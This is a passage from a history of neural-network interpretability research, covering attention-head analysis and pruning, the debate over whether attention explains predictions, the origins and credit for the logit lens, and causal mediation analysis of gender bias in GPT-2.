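Clark and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion by combining heads. They trained a probe on the attention weights of all 144 heads and the word vectors for each pair of words, and it linked 77% of words correctly. A probe with only the attention weights got 61%, and a small network with only the word vectors and the distance between the words got 58%. Much of the 77% therefore depends on the word vectors, although the full probe reached only 30% on a BERT with mostly random weights. The two groups' results are compatible, since syntax can be spread over many heads even if no single head can parse a sentence.

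### Attention as a way of doing nothing

Most attention in BERT has little to do with grammar. BERT's input contains a separator token at the end of each text. In 1,000 Wikipedia passages, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to these separators. A typical passage had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total.

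Heads working at the separator put over 90% of their weight on the separators themselves. This suggests that the separator does not collect a summary of the passage, since that would require attending broadly to the text. Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply. In the head that links objects to their verbs, for example, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. As a check, the researchers computed how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's prediction loss. From layer 5 onward, changing the weight on separators had very little effect.

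GPT-2 does something similar with the first token of a text. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, saw many heads put all their attention there when the pattern they usually followed was absent, and suggested giving the model a dedicated empty position instead. Researchers later called such tokens attention sinks. The softmax helps explain them, because it makes a head's attention weights add up to one even when no token is relevant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reproduces the problem in a simplified mathematical model, where heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to attend to irrelevant ones. A modified softmax reduces this noise in the model.

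Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, tried to estimate how many heads could be doing anything linguistic. They worked with BERT-base after fine-tuning, which means further training on a particular task, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. They sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five patterns:

- vertical stripes, where every word attends to the same special tokens
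- diagonals, where each word attends to its neighbour
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where words attend within their own sentence
- everything else, which they called heterogeneous

Kovaleva and colleagues then trained an image classifier on these examples and applied it to attention maps from seven tasks. It classified between 32% and 61% of the maps as heterogeneous, depending on the task. They treated this as an upper limit on the share of heads that might capture linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators. They also cited a blog post that had already described similar patterns, so NLP researchers sometimes credited work outside the academic literature.

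Later work cast doubt on inferring a head's function from how its attention map looks. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) measures how much each input word contributes to a head's output instead of how much attention its position gets, and by that measure the stripes and diagonals largely fade. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) removes the part of the attention weights that cannot affect a head's output. This leaves fewer vertical stripes, which supports the idea that attention to separators has little effect. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports almost no correlation (0.015) between whether a head had a heterogeneous map and whether it was among the heads that best survived pruning.

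### Removing heads

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Voita and colleagues used it to find out whether the heads without a clear role mattered. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_i$ and continued training the encoder with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Gradient descent can't optimise a direct count of open gates, so they made each gate a random variable and penalised its probability of being open. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. They froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it could not compensate for the deleted heads.

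On the WMT English-to-Russian data, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely translations match human ones. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, they kept only four heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. Heads with identifiable roles were removed last, and a model with 17 heads left still had all of those roles.

The experiment measures how few heads a model needs after adapting, so it does not show that the original model made no use of the other 38. The encoder kept learning during the pruning, and Voita and colleagues saw some roles move between heads. For example, positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as well.

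Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining, in a large English–French translation model and a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed one head at a time, only eight of the translation model's 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference, and four of those eight removals improved the translations. Many layers also worked about as well with a single head. The main exception was the translation model's last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU.

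Testing every combination of heads would take far too long, so they needed a quick way to rank them. They gave each head a mask $\xi_h$, equal to 1 if the head is present and 0 if it is removed, and scored the head by how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to that mask:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

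Here $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on input $x$. The second form follows from the chain rule, because the mask multiplies that output. If the loss were linear in the mask between 1 and 0, the derivative would give the size of the change from removing the head. It isn't, so the score is an approximation, but one forward and one backward pass per example are enough to score all the heads. The absolute value prevents examples where the head helps from cancelling those where it hurts.

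Michel and colleagues stated that their score is equivalent to one that Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues had published in 2017 for pruning image networks. By this history's criteria, they applied a known method to a new component and credited its source. Attribution patching, a later mechanistic method, uses the same kind of linear approximation. Researchers still compare pruning methods with the score. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) reports that pruning by this score tends to remove heads from the lower layers first, and combines the score with a measure of how spread out each head's attention is.

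Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of all heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT, in order of this score, before performance noticeably suffered. After that it dropped sharply. Although 88 of the 96 encoder heads seemed dispensable one at a time, removing 80% of the encoder heads together lowered the BLEU score from 36 to about 30. One head can evidently make up for the loss of another, so a head may still be useful even if removing it alone does no harm.

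Kovaleva and colleagues "disabled" heads in another way, by making them attend equally to every token, so that information still flowed through each head but without its learned pattern. Every task had at least one head that could be disabled to improve the score, by up to 1.2 percentage points. Disabling the entire first layer improved the score on one task by 3.2 points. The largest gains came on the two smallest of the seven data sets, where chance has the most influence.

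Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that linked words such as "agitated" to the person feeling it, but disabling either head did not reduce accuracy on any task. They inferred that the fine-tuned models did not rely on this information, although another head might have supplied it instead. In two tasks that compare a pair of sentences, the heads that mattered attended to words that appeared in both sentences.

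### Does attention explain a prediction?

Meanwhile, NLP researchers were arguing over a more popular use of attention, in which many papers coloured the words of an input by their attention weights and presented the result as the reason for the model's answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's answer, using bidirectional recurrent networks that classify a text from a single attention-weighted average of their hidden states.

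They reasoned that if attention explained the answer, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, so they compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation with the gradients was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 for a simpler model that did not mix information between words before applying attention. They suspected that the mixing caused the lower correlation, since a weight on one word's hidden state may really concern its neighbours.

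They also looked for different attention weights that would give the same answer. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Weights that favoured "was" instead produced the same output, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random also often made little difference to the output.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without any model that would produce them. With around 179 words to weight and only one number to match, finding an alternative is easy. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

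They first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two news data sets the classifier did almost as well as before, so attention could not have explained much on those data sets. They then trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but their attention weights usually differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found.

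To test whether the adversarial weights were as meaningful as the original ones, they used each set to guide a simple classifier that looked at each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 (F1, where 1 is perfect) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The original weights had therefore captured something about which words matter. On one of the two medical data sets, however, the original and adversarial weights worked equally well.

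Both groups agreed that a model can make the same prediction with quite different attention weights, so the weights can't be the only faithful account of how it made that prediction. They disagreed about what an explanation has to be. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought attention could offer a plausible rationale, one that makes sense to a person, even where it doesn't faithfully record the computation. Neither group tested transformers, which have many heads in many layers.

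Researchers studying attention heads mostly accepted the warning and limited their claims. Clark and colleagues replied that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, and that a head that follows syntax is interesting even if the model doesn't always use it. In a later paper on the same visualisation tool, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), Vig acknowledged that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions.

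### Repeated words in GPT-2

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) gives the description closest to later mechanistic findings. Vig and Belinkov ran the smallest version of GPT-2 on sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, which they excluded from the analysis. For each head, they measured the average distance between the attending word and its target, and collected the sentences that produced the strongest attention.

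One head (layer 5, head 1, counting from zero) had the longest average attention distance, 14.2 tokens, but its attention was among the most concentrated. Vig and Belinkov observed that it focuses on individual words in repeated phrases, which can be far apart. This behavior resembles that of an induction head, which mechanistic researchers later described as continuing a repeated sequence.

Vig and Belinkov give a similar example from another head. In a sentence about the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, GPT-2 splits the acronym AMSA into "AM" and "SA". At "AM", the head attends to "Safety", which helps predict "SA". They concluded from such cases that GPT-2's heads often attend to whatever is most useful for predicting the next token.

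The paper didn't test whether these heads cause the model to copy. That would have required showing that a head raises the probability of the repeated word, or that the model repeats phrases less well without it. The paper also didn't test random sequences, which would separate a general copying rule from familiarity with common phrases. It deserves credit for an early description of the attention pattern, but it didn't explain how a head finds its target.

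### Heads in combination

By the end of 2019, NLP researchers had good evidence that individual heads in several models specialise, and that trained models can lose many heads with little harm. They had used both attention maps and interventions, but seldom to study the same behaviour in the same head. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites Clark and colleagues and Vig and Belinkov as examples of mechanistic interpretability, the newer name for this work.

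The 2019 studies hardly examined how heads work together. A head in layer 5 computes its queries and keys from hidden states that heads in earlier layers have changed, so it may attend to the right word only because an earlier head added information to that word's hidden state. The later head's attention map can't reveal this dependence. Removing the earlier head would show that it matters, but not that it matters because the later head uses its output.

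The nearest thing to an exception is *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019), which presents another visualisation tool. Hoover and colleagues hid the word "escape" in the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and looked at what BERT's heads collected at that position. In one middle layer, no single head seemed to look for the verb's object, but two heads together did. They tested only one sentence, though, and the two heads worked in parallel within the same layer. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic researchers with a real advance in moving from single heads, which Kovaleva and colleagues studied, to interacting pairs. Those researchers knew at least some of the earlier work, since *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) cites the studies by Voita, Clark and Htut and their colleagues.

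## 2017 to 2020: Reading predictions out of the middle layers

A neural network normally applies its output layer only to the last hidden state. Researchers can also apply it to the hidden state of a middle layer to see what the network would output if it stopped there. Vision researchers tried this in 2017, and an NLP group did in January 2020. In August 2020, a blogger used the same method and called it the logit lens. It became a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability under that name.

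### Reusing the classifier of an image network

Residual networks are image classifiers in which each block of layers adds something to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$$

Transformers have the same structure. By 2017 some researchers thought that the blocks of such a network gradually refine a single representation, and Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, tried to make this idea precise. If each block adds only a little, the network's loss is approximately

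$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(h_i)$ is the loss the network would have if its final classifier read the hidden state $h_i$ directly, so the formula already treats middle layers as possible inputs to the classifier. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it tends to produce blocks whose additions point against the gradient, which makes the dot products negative. Each block then works like a small step of gradient descent on the hidden state. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the additions tended to point against the gradient, most clearly in the later blocks.

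If the later blocks only refine an answer, the final classifier should also work on earlier hidden states. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by applying it after earlier blocks. One of their networks has 54 blocks in three stages of 18, and the hidden state changes size between stages, so the classifier could be applied only to the last 18 blocks. Accuracy rose very gradually from block to block.

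They also ran the last block 20 more times than in training, scaling down what it added so that the hidden state didn't grow too large. Accuracy on borderline test pictures, where a small change in probability would flip the answer, rose from 43% to 53%. There were only about 51 such pictures, so this is weak evidence.

Unlike Alain and Bengio's probes, a reused classifier can't adapt to the form information takes at each layer, so it works only if the middle layers represent things in much the same way as the last layer does. Its success is therefore evidence of that similarity, which a probe doesn't need in order to succeed.

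The argument about gradients applies to any network with residual connections, including transformers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open GPT-style model. At every layer, the addition pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, since the cosine never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, but it was far stronger than would be expected from random vectors of the same dimension.

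### Early exit

Engineers wanted predictions from middle layers because a model that stops early on easy inputs saves computation. Systems such as DeeBERT (2020) add a trained classifier to each layer of BERT. When a classifier is confident enough, the model skips the remaining layers. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) lists four papers from 2020 alone that trained classifiers this way.

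A classifier for each layer needs few weights when there are only a few possible answers, but a language model must score every token in its vocabulary. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Training a new output matrix for every layer would add about 80 million weights per layer and 3.9 billion in total, more than twice as many as the model itself has, while reusing the existing output matrix would add none.

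Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as an early-exiting technique, which is a fair description of the procedure. But early-exit researchers changed the model to get a correct answer as soon as possible, so they had no reason to care whether the original output layer could already decode predictions from the middle layers.

### BERT's output layer recovers the input

In January 2020, Kao, Wu and colleagues asked the question in their paper's title, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* They wanted to study hidden states without training a probe because, as Hewitt and Liang had shown, it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the model has learned.

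They gave BERT sentences with no words masked and saved the hidden state at every position after every layer. They then fed each hidden state to BERT's pretrained output layer, a classifier with one hidden layer that scores every token in the vocabulary. The top-scoring token at each position gave them a decoded sentence for each layer, which they compared with the input. Here are some results for one film-review sentence.

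| Layer | Decoded sentence |
|---|---|
| Input | it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements. |
| 1 | itme s a bittersweetckle lyrical mix of elements, |
| 4 | it was s aconsweet and lyrical mix of elements. |
| 8 | it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements. |
| 12 | .'s a sadseet and lyrical mix of elements. |

The output layer had received only last-layer states in training, yet it reproduced most of the sentence from every layer shown. On a set of film reviews, it recovered more than 80% of the input tokens from the middle layers of most models, including BERT-base and several sizes of ALBERT, a BERT variant whose layers all share the same weights. Results on two other data sets were similar. Fine-tuning a model for a task affected only the last few layers.

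There were two exceptions. BERT-large did much worse than BERT-base, especially in its early layers. Accuracy was also lower at layer 0, where the hidden state is the word's vector before any layer has processed it. The token's identity is certainly present at layer 0, so the output layer can fail to read information that the hidden state contains.

Kao and colleagues considered whether layer normalisation and skip connections, which carry each hidden state past a layer, might explain the result. They doubted it because BERT-large also has both. This means the two features don't guarantee the result, but skip connections could still make it much more likely.

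Kao and colleagues inferred that each layer changes its input only slightly, so repeating layers should do little harm. ALBERT-large still reproduced about 80% of the input after they extended it to 50 layers. They then duplicated layers in models before fine-tuning, which raised scores by about 1 F1 point on a question-answering test and 0.6 percentage points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Jastrzębski and colleagues had likewise reused a classifier and repeated a layer, for related reasons. Kao and colleagues cite neither them nor the work on early exit, and call their own approach "a brand new way" to analyse the layers of BERT-based models.

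### The logit lens

Seven months later, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, applied GPT-2's unembedding to the model's middle layers. The post names this method the logit lens and introduces the result as an observation "I have not seen made elsewhere". It contrasts the method with other research on transformers, which had mostly looked at attention.

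Because a hidden state is a running sum, one can write the model's logits in terms of the state after any layer $l$ and what the attention heads ($a^k$) and feed-forward parts ($f^k$) of the later layers add to it:

$$\text{LN}\Big(h^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} (a^k + f^k)\Big)\, W_U$$

where LN is layer normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets everything the later layers would add to zero:

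$$\text{LogitLens}(h^l) = \text{LN}(h^l)\, W_U$$

A toy model can illustrate this with "The keys to the cabinet" again. Its hidden state has only two numbers, its vocabulary holds only "is" and "are", and it has no normalisation. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "is" and (0, 1) for "are". If the hidden state at "cabinet" is (2, 1) after some middle layer, the lens gives logits of 2 and 1, which the softmax converts to a 73% probability for "is". Later layers add (0, 2), perhaps because an attention head has copied the plural information from "keys". The final state is (2, 3), so the model predicts "are" with 73% probability.

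The lens only works if a given direction means the same thing in every layer. A network could store the two numbers in reverse order in its middle layers and swap them back at the end. Its output would be identical, but the lens would read "are" from the middle layer instead of "is". The blog post illustrates this with a hypothetical GPT-2 in which each layer rotates the hidden state arbitrarily.

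The post gives two reasons why the real GPT-2 doesn't do this. Residual connections pass the hidden state on unchanged except for what each layer adds, so the layers tend to keep a shared basis unless training favours changing it. GPT-style models are also usually trained with weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights. Two half-size changes together add half the penalty of one full-size change, so training favours many small steps over a few large ones.

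One of the post's examples comes from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which calls GPT-3 "an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters". GPT-2's tokenizer splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and further pieces. At "aut", a middle layer predicts "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor"), and later layers change this to the correct continuation. At "175", the prediction changes from "million" to a comma, although the next word is "billion", so later layers don't always move toward the right answer.

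The earliest layers generally produced either nonsense or words that were at least the right part of speech, and later layers produced better guesses. The model's final choice was often among the top candidates by the middle of the network, even when it wasn't yet first.

Another example shows a limit of the method. The text contains "plasma" twice, in two nearly identical phrases. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second occurrence, but in the lens the word ranks low until the last few layers. The model must have kept the word available somewhere, in a form or at a position where the lens didn't show it. The post warns that the lens shows only some of what happens inside the model, and newer guides make the same point. *PatchLens* (2026), for instance, notes that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

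### The two procedures compared

Apart from the name, the logit lens differs little from what Kao and colleagues had done.

| Step | Kao and colleagues | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT and ALBERT | GPT-2 |
| Input | Whole sentences, nothing masked | Text in which each position has access only to itself and earlier tokens |
| Hidden states | Every layer and position | Every layer and position |
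| Decoder | The model's own output layer, with one hidden layer | The model's own normalisation and unembedding |
| Extra training | None | None |
| Main comparison | The input token at the same position | The model's final prediction |
| Usual result in the middle layers | The input token | A guess at the next token |

The decoders differ because BERT's output layer includes an extra nonlinear step, while GPT-2's is a single matrix multiplication after normalisation. GPT-2's simpler output layer makes the logit lens easier to extend, because researchers can apply the same matrix to what a single attention head adds. BERT's extra step makes it harder to separate out one head's contribution.

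BERT also normalises its hidden states after each addition, whereas GPT-2 normalises the input to each layer but not the running sum. Belrose and colleagues say that the logit lens is designed mainly for models like GPT-2. Kao and colleagues' results show that a similar procedure can also work on models like BERT, at least for recovering the input.

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that one procedure returns the input word and the other returns a guess at the next word. Why do their outputs differ if both read hidden states through the model's own output layer?

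### How training could explain the difference

BERT is trained to restore the original token at each masked position, so the correct output at position 5 is the fifth token. When nothing is masked, the hidden state at position 5 starts as that token's own vector, so the layers in between don't need to move it away from that vector.

GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, so the hidden state at position 5 starts as the vector of the fifth token but must end as a prediction of the sixth. The blog post "interpreting GPT: the logit lens" (2020) found that the first layer already made the hidden state look more like the final prediction than like the input. nostalgebraist, who wrote the post, had expected early layers to resemble the input and late layers the output, with a gradual change in the middle.

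One reader found the large change in the first layer less surprising. Training adjusts even the initial word vectors to help predict the next token, and the first layer is where the model starts to combine information from many words.

The post also overstated how completely the input vanishes. It originally measured only how far each layer's distribution was from the final output. At two readers' suggestion, its author later measured the distance from the input token as well. This distance still jumped after the first layer, but by much less. Many input tokens also kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, much higher than one would expect if the layers had discarded them. "Plasma" was especially well preserved at its first appearance, where a later position might need to copy it.

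Kao and colleagues ran BERT on unmasked text, where the input token and the correct output are the same, so they could not distinguish a layer that still holds its input from one that has already reached the final answer. They left out masks on purpose, because users of BERT don't normally mask anything in downstream tasks. With a word masked, the hidden state would start from the mask and have to become a prediction, which is much closer to what happens in GPT-2. Without masks, they could not see a prediction form over many layers, which is what made the logit lens interesting.

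Masked training doesn't make every layer copy its input perfectly either. In the film-review example, the last layer did worse than the eighth. BERT's training scores the output at only about 15% of positions, most of them masked, so the last layer is rarely trained to reproduce visible words. Another reader of the blog post, Volpato, quoted research suggesting that masked models partly lose a token's identity in the middle layers and recreate it at the top. This is compatible with the 80% figure, since a hidden state can lose some information about a token and still rank it first, but it fits poorly with the decoded sentence above.

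The training objective also can't fully explain GPT-2's early jump. Belrose and colleagues applied the logit lens to BLOOM and to the smallest OPT model, both of which learn to predict the next token, as GPT-2 does. In more than half of their layers, the top result was often the *input* token. Next-token training requires the hidden state to become a prediction by the final layer, but the change can happen early or late. The early jump is therefore a property of GPT-2 and perhaps some similar models. On others, such as GPT-Neo, the lens gave little intelligible output until late in the network. These problems led to the tuned lens, which uses a trained correction for each layer.

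### Who received the credit

The blog post doesn't cite Kao and colleagues, Jastrzębski and colleagues, or the work on early exit. Its reference for the idea that a transformer refines a guess is the Universal Transformer, an earlier architecture that applies the same layer repeatedly. A reader later pointed out in the comments that Kao and colleagues had invented "essentially the same technique" a few months earlier, and asked people who cite the post to consider citing their paper too. The reader guessed that the post had the most academic citations of any on LessWrong.

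That request doesn't seem to have had much effect on later accounts. Belrose and colleagues cite the blog post and trace the idea of gradual refinement to Jastrzębski and colleagues, but they don't cite Kao and colleagues. Langedijk and colleagues compare the lens with earlier NLP work that projected hidden states into the vocabulary, including a 2019 paper by Saphra and Lopez. They also review early exit at some length, but they don't mention Kao and colleagues either. They describe the logit lens as a method only for decoder-only models, such as the GPT family. BERT is an encoder, so the paper by Kao and colleagues would have been directly relevant.

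Most general introductions name a single source for the lens. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that nostalgebraist first introduced it, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) give the same origin. This is accurate for the name and for the use on GPT-2. A teaching chapter by Bau Lab also calls nostalgebraist's post the first attempt to interpret the internal workings of a GPT-like model, which is wrong because Vig and Belinkov had already published their study of GPT-2's attention heads in 2019.

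On the three questions set out earlier, the logit lens blog post uses almost the same procedure as Kao and colleagues, makes different claims, and does not cite them. Kao and colleagues concluded that BERT's layers change the input so little that one can duplicate them. The blog post concluded that GPT-2's layers turn the input into a prediction and then refine it. The logit lens is therefore a rediscovered method with a new finding. Its author reported not having seen the observation elsewhere, which suggests an independent rediscovery, and nothing in the record points to borrowing.

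Kao and colleagues deserve credit for applying a language model's own output layer to all its hidden states before the blog post did. The blog post deserves credit for showing what this reveals about next-token prediction and for explaining why the method could work, which Kao and colleagues had left open. But Kao and colleagues had also overlooked earlier work by Jastrzębski and colleagues, who had reused a trained classifier on middle layers more than two years before, in a field that both later authors could have searched.

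## 2020 to 2021: Causal mediation and interchange interventions

Decoding a middle layer shows what a model could predict from a hidden state, but not whether the later layers use that information. In April 2020, two NLP groups published a more direct test. They ran a model on two inputs, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and recorded how the output changed. Mechanistic interpretability researchers now call this activation patching.

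Replacing an attention head's output with its output on another sentence has an advantage over setting it to zero. The head may never output zero on real text, so zeroing it may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to what the head normally does. The model does produce the swapped-in value on real text, and researchers can choose two sentences that differ in only one respect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats zeroing and swapping as versions of the same experiment, in which researchers fix a component at an alternative value and measure the change in the output.

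### Hybrid images in 2018

Vision researchers had swapped activations before either NLP group did. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, worked with image generators, networks that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. They generated two pictures and saved one layer's activations for each. They then replaced a chosen group of channels in the first picture's activations with the second picture's values and ran the remaining layers. They called the result a hybrid.

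To find out what a group of channels $\mathcal{E}$ controls, they repeated this with many random pairs and averaged the change at each pixel:

$$IM(\mathcal{E}) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left|\,Y_{\mathcal{E} \leftarrow z_2}(z_1) - Y(z_1)\right|$$

Here $Y(z_1)$ is the picture generated from the random numbers $z_1$, and $Y_{\mathcal{E} \leftarrow z_2}(z_1)$ is the picture generated from $z_1$ when the channels in $\mathcal{E}$ take their values from the run on $z_2$. Besserve and colleagues wanted to find groups of channels that each control one aspect of a picture, so that they could, for example, put an object in front of an unfamiliar background. They described the differences as causal effects and cited Judea Pearl's work on counterfactuals, which both NLP groups also drew on.

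Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the two NLP papers of 2020 with the first use of the technique on neural networks. Besserve and colleagues used it about 16 months earlier, so that credit can hold only for language models. Neither NLP group discusses the hybrid images, but they had different goals and could have reached the idea through Pearl, so there is no reason to suspect that they borrowed it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

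Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, where James Robins and Sander Greenland developed it in 1992 and Pearl in 2001. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it. The aspirin is the mediator, because it has its own effect on the disease. The total effect is the whole difference the drug makes. The direct effect is the difference the drug would make if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. The indirect effect is the difference it would make to give patients no drug but as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

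Doctors have to estimate these effects from groups of people because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But researchers can run a neural network on the same input as often as they like and set any internal value by hand.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used an edit to the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin. For a prompt $u$ such as "The nurse said that", they measured gender bias as

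$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{he} \mid u)}{p(\text{she} \mid u)}$$

A value below 1 means that the model follows the stereotype of nurses as women. The edit replaces "nurse" with "man". If $z$ is the component under study, the three effects are

$$TE = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 \qquad NDE = \frac{y_{\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 \qquad NIE = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

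where $z_{\text{nurse}}$ is the component's value in the run on the original prompt and $z_{\text{man}}$ its value in the run on the edited one. TE is the total effect. NDE and NIE are the natural direct and indirect effects, where "natural" means that the component always takes a value it would have had in one of the two runs. The table works through the definitions for one neuron, with invented probabilities.

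| Prompt | Neuron's value from | p(he) | p(she) | Ratio $y$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | (baseline) |
| man | man | 30% | 5% | 6 | total: 11 |
| man | nurse | 20% | 5% | 4 | direct: 7 |
| nurse | man | 15% | 15% | 1 | indirect: 1 |

The last row shows activation patching. The prompt still contains "nurse", but one neuron has the value it would have had for "man", and this change alone removes the model's preference for "she". The numbers in Vig and colleagues' own example are more extreme. The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "nurse", and 31.5% and 2.4% after "man", for a total effect of about 93.

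In a linear model the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total, but here they add up to 8 instead of 11. The neuron's apparent importance depends on which run receives the swap, because the neuron affects $y$ more when the rest of the network is also processing "man". Giving it the "man" value in the "nurse" run raises $y$ by 0.5, while giving it the "nurse" value in the "man" run lowers $y$ by 2.

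In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this discrepancy an interaction effect. They ranked attention heads by the size of their effects, once for each direction of the swap. The two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.996) on a subject–verb agreement task, in which the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation was 0.603 on the gender-bias task and far lower on some tasks with less similar prompts. The interaction shrinks when the two runs have similar internal states.

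### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, and repeated some tests on BERT and four other models. To study neurons, they put 169 professions into 17 sentence templates, for 2,873 prompts, and swapped neuron activations only at the profession's position.

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences from two existing tests, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he". They swapped the heads' attention weights instead of their outputs. This changes how much a head attends to each position, while the value vectors at those positions still come from the original run.

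On Winobias, swapping ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as swapping all of them. The first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. However, many other heads reduced the effect, so the remaining 134 may have made large contributions that cancelled out.

One of the strongest heads attended to the person who fit the stereotype. Vig had picked out the same head in 2019 from attention maps, and now there was evidence that its attention affects the output.

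About 4% of GPT-2 small's neurons were enough to match the total effect on the professions. More than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first hidden layer. The embeddings' role is to be expected, because swapping the whole embedding of "nurse" for that of "man" is the same as changing the word in the prompt. The embeddings must therefore carry the full effect, whatever the later layers do.

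The total effect is also an imperfect measure of bias. Suppose a model had no stereotype about nurses, so that $y$ was 1 for "nurse", but strongly preferred "he" after "man", with $y$ at 13. Its total effect would be 12. Some of the neurons with large indirect effects may therefore represent the ordinary meaning of "man". The Winobias sentences partly avoid this problem, because the edit changes only a pronoun and the model has to link it to a profession. On those sentences, the total effect rose from 0.12 in the smallest GPT-2 to 1.05 in the largest, compared with 0.07 for GPT-2 small with random weights.

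Vig and colleagues also compared swapping components one at a time with swapping them all at once. The separate effects of heads added up to nearly their joint effect, but those of neurons fell far short. In the smallest model, the neurons' separate effects added up to 6.8, while their joint effect was 130.9. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce each other.

Part of that gap could come from measuring effects as a ratio. A neuron that adds a fixed amount to the logit for "he" multiplies $y$, so independent contributions compound. If 100 neurons each raised $y$ by 5%, their separate effects would add up to 5, but together they would multiply $y$ by 131. Vig and colleagues also tried other measures and report that their results held.

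Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads roughly added up to the total effect, which they had not expected from such a nonlinear model. They explain that changing "she" to "he" is a small edit that changes the internal states so little that there is hardly any interaction.

The results for BERT and the two similar models in the study were less consistent. These models don't predict the next word, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method but not under another.

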